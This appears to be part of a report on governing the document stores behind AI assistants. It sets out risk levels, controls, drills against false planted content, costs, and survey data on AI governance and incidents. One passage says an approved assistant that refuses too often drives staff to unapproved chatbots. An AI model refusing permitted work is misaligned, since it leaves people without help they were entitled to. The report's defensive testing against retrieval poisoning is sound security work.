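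| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | A few known employees | Many employees, and outsiders through a reviewed feed | The public, or agents that share memories without approval |
| Who relies on it | The team that wrote the content | Other staff, who can check the answers | Customers, or anyone who cannot check |
| What it can do | Answer questions | Draft letters or payments for a person to approve | Send, pay, delete or change records by itself |
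| Programme | A named owner, version history and a yearly review | An inventory, origin and content checks, separate approval of changes, expiry dates, logs and memory rules | Level 2, plus an independent check before each consequential action and someone who can stop the system at any hour |
| Tests | Remove one document a year | Monthly marked documents, quarterly drills and a yearly ownership audit | Monthly drills as well, and informed attackers before launch and after major changes |

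A system should normally be assigned the highest level it reaches in any of the first three rows. The three engineers with their forty manuals are at level 1, and the insurer's claims assistant is at level 2. If the insurer let the assistant release payments under £500 without approval, it would move to level 3 even if its data stayed the same.

The rule is sometimes too strict. A public chatbot that gives a shop's opening hours would be at level 3 because customers rely on it, although a mistake would only lead to a wasted trip. Its owner could reasonably choose a lower level and record why. No experiment supports these exact boundaries or test frequencies, so an organisation should adjust them as it gets its own results. It should also reconsider a system's level whenever someone connects a new source or tool.

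### What the programme costs

The insurer would spend about 1,500 hours a year, close to one full-time job, on quarterly rechecks of the riskiest documents, daily alarms and four half-day drills for five people. Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on how often false content gets in.

In the bumper example, removing the rule in two days instead of 14 prevents about 750 wrong answers. Suppose staff catch nine in ten of these, and each of the remaining 75 leads to a £200 overpayment. The faster removal then saves £15,000. If the extra work costs £50,000 a year, the insurer needs three or four such incidents annually to break even on overpayments alone. One missed inspection that returns an unsafe car to the road could change that calculation. The rechecks also catch ordinary outdated documents, which may be a larger benefit.

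Review delays updates, which makes some answers out of date. If staff ask the same number of questions about a price list, and a correct new list waits two days for approval every month, the exposure formula gives 240 outdated answers a month. That is 2,880 a year, more than the 1,680 answers affected by one false rule that stays for two weeks. Most of the outdated answers would do little harm if prices had risen by 1.5%, but delaying a safety correction could do a great deal of harm. Reviewers should therefore handle corrections first.

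Technical layers have their own drawbacks. The defence that Mohanty and colleagues tested could need six model calls per question instead of one. With no attack under way, it discarded a sound passage for 11 of 100 questions.

If the approved assistant becomes slow or refuses too often, staff may paste claim files into a public chatbot, where the insurer's controls don't apply. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control*, an account of IBM's 2026 survey of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches, reports that 43% had security incidents involving AI tools they had not approved, up from 20% a year earlier. The survey does not show that strict rules drove people to these tools, and most of the governance controls it measured had become less common. The insurer can look for unapproved tools in sign-in logs and expense claims, and ask staff why they prefer them.

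### What organisations do now

Companies that sell data or security products paid for much of the survey evidence. For example, the data-management companies DataHub and Ohalo sponsored *Harnessing Unstructured Data for AI Innovation* (Petrie and Adrian, 2026), a survey of 225 data and AI leaders for the research firm BARC. In that survey, 70% said that less than half of their unstructured data, such as documents and emails, was discoverable and usable for analytics or AI. Lineage controls were inconsistent or absent at 28% of organisations, but only 7% of respondents named lineage among their three main obstacles.

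Even so, BARC's *Unstructured data remains the biggest blind spot in production AI* reports that 79% of respondents believed they could get value from this data without breaking governance controls. However, 35% could not trace its use across their systems. IDM's *Unstructured Data Gap Stalls Enterprise AI* describes a survey of 325 business leaders, commissioned by the software company Hyland. In that survey, 39% considered their unstructured data, such as documents, at least somewhat prepared for AI, while 65% said the same of structured data, such as database tables.

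In IBM's 2026 survey, 68% of the breached organisations had no finished AI governance policy, up from 63% a year earlier (IBM, 2025). ComplexDiscovery breaks the 68% into 35% with no policy and 33% still writing one. Only 25% tested their systems with simulated attacks, and 19% said their governance and security teams worked together on AI. IBM sells security products, the sample was not random, and each year's survey covers different organisations, so the figures do not establish a trend among companies generally.

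### Does governance reduce incidents?

No published study seems to compare incident rates at similar organisations with and without a data-governance programme. A survey by the business school Drexel LeBow and the data company Precisely (2026) found that 71% of organisations with such programmes reported high trust in their data, compared with 50% of those without. High trust does not show that the data are accurate, and organisations with better data may be more likely to start a programme.

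*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) comes closer to answering the question. The researchers examined 480 publicly reported AI incidents, of which organisations had detected only 24 through their own monitoring. Of those 24, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others. But the researchers counted how an incident was detected as part of their evidence of compliance, so part of that gap results from how they defined compliance.

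Their data also cannot show how many incidents monitoring prevented, because it includes only incidents that occurred. They note that problems which organisations find and fix internally probably appear less often in the public database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that definitions and reporting practices vary widely, which makes organisations harder to compare. An organisation that starts checking its documents may record more incidents simply because it is now looking for them.
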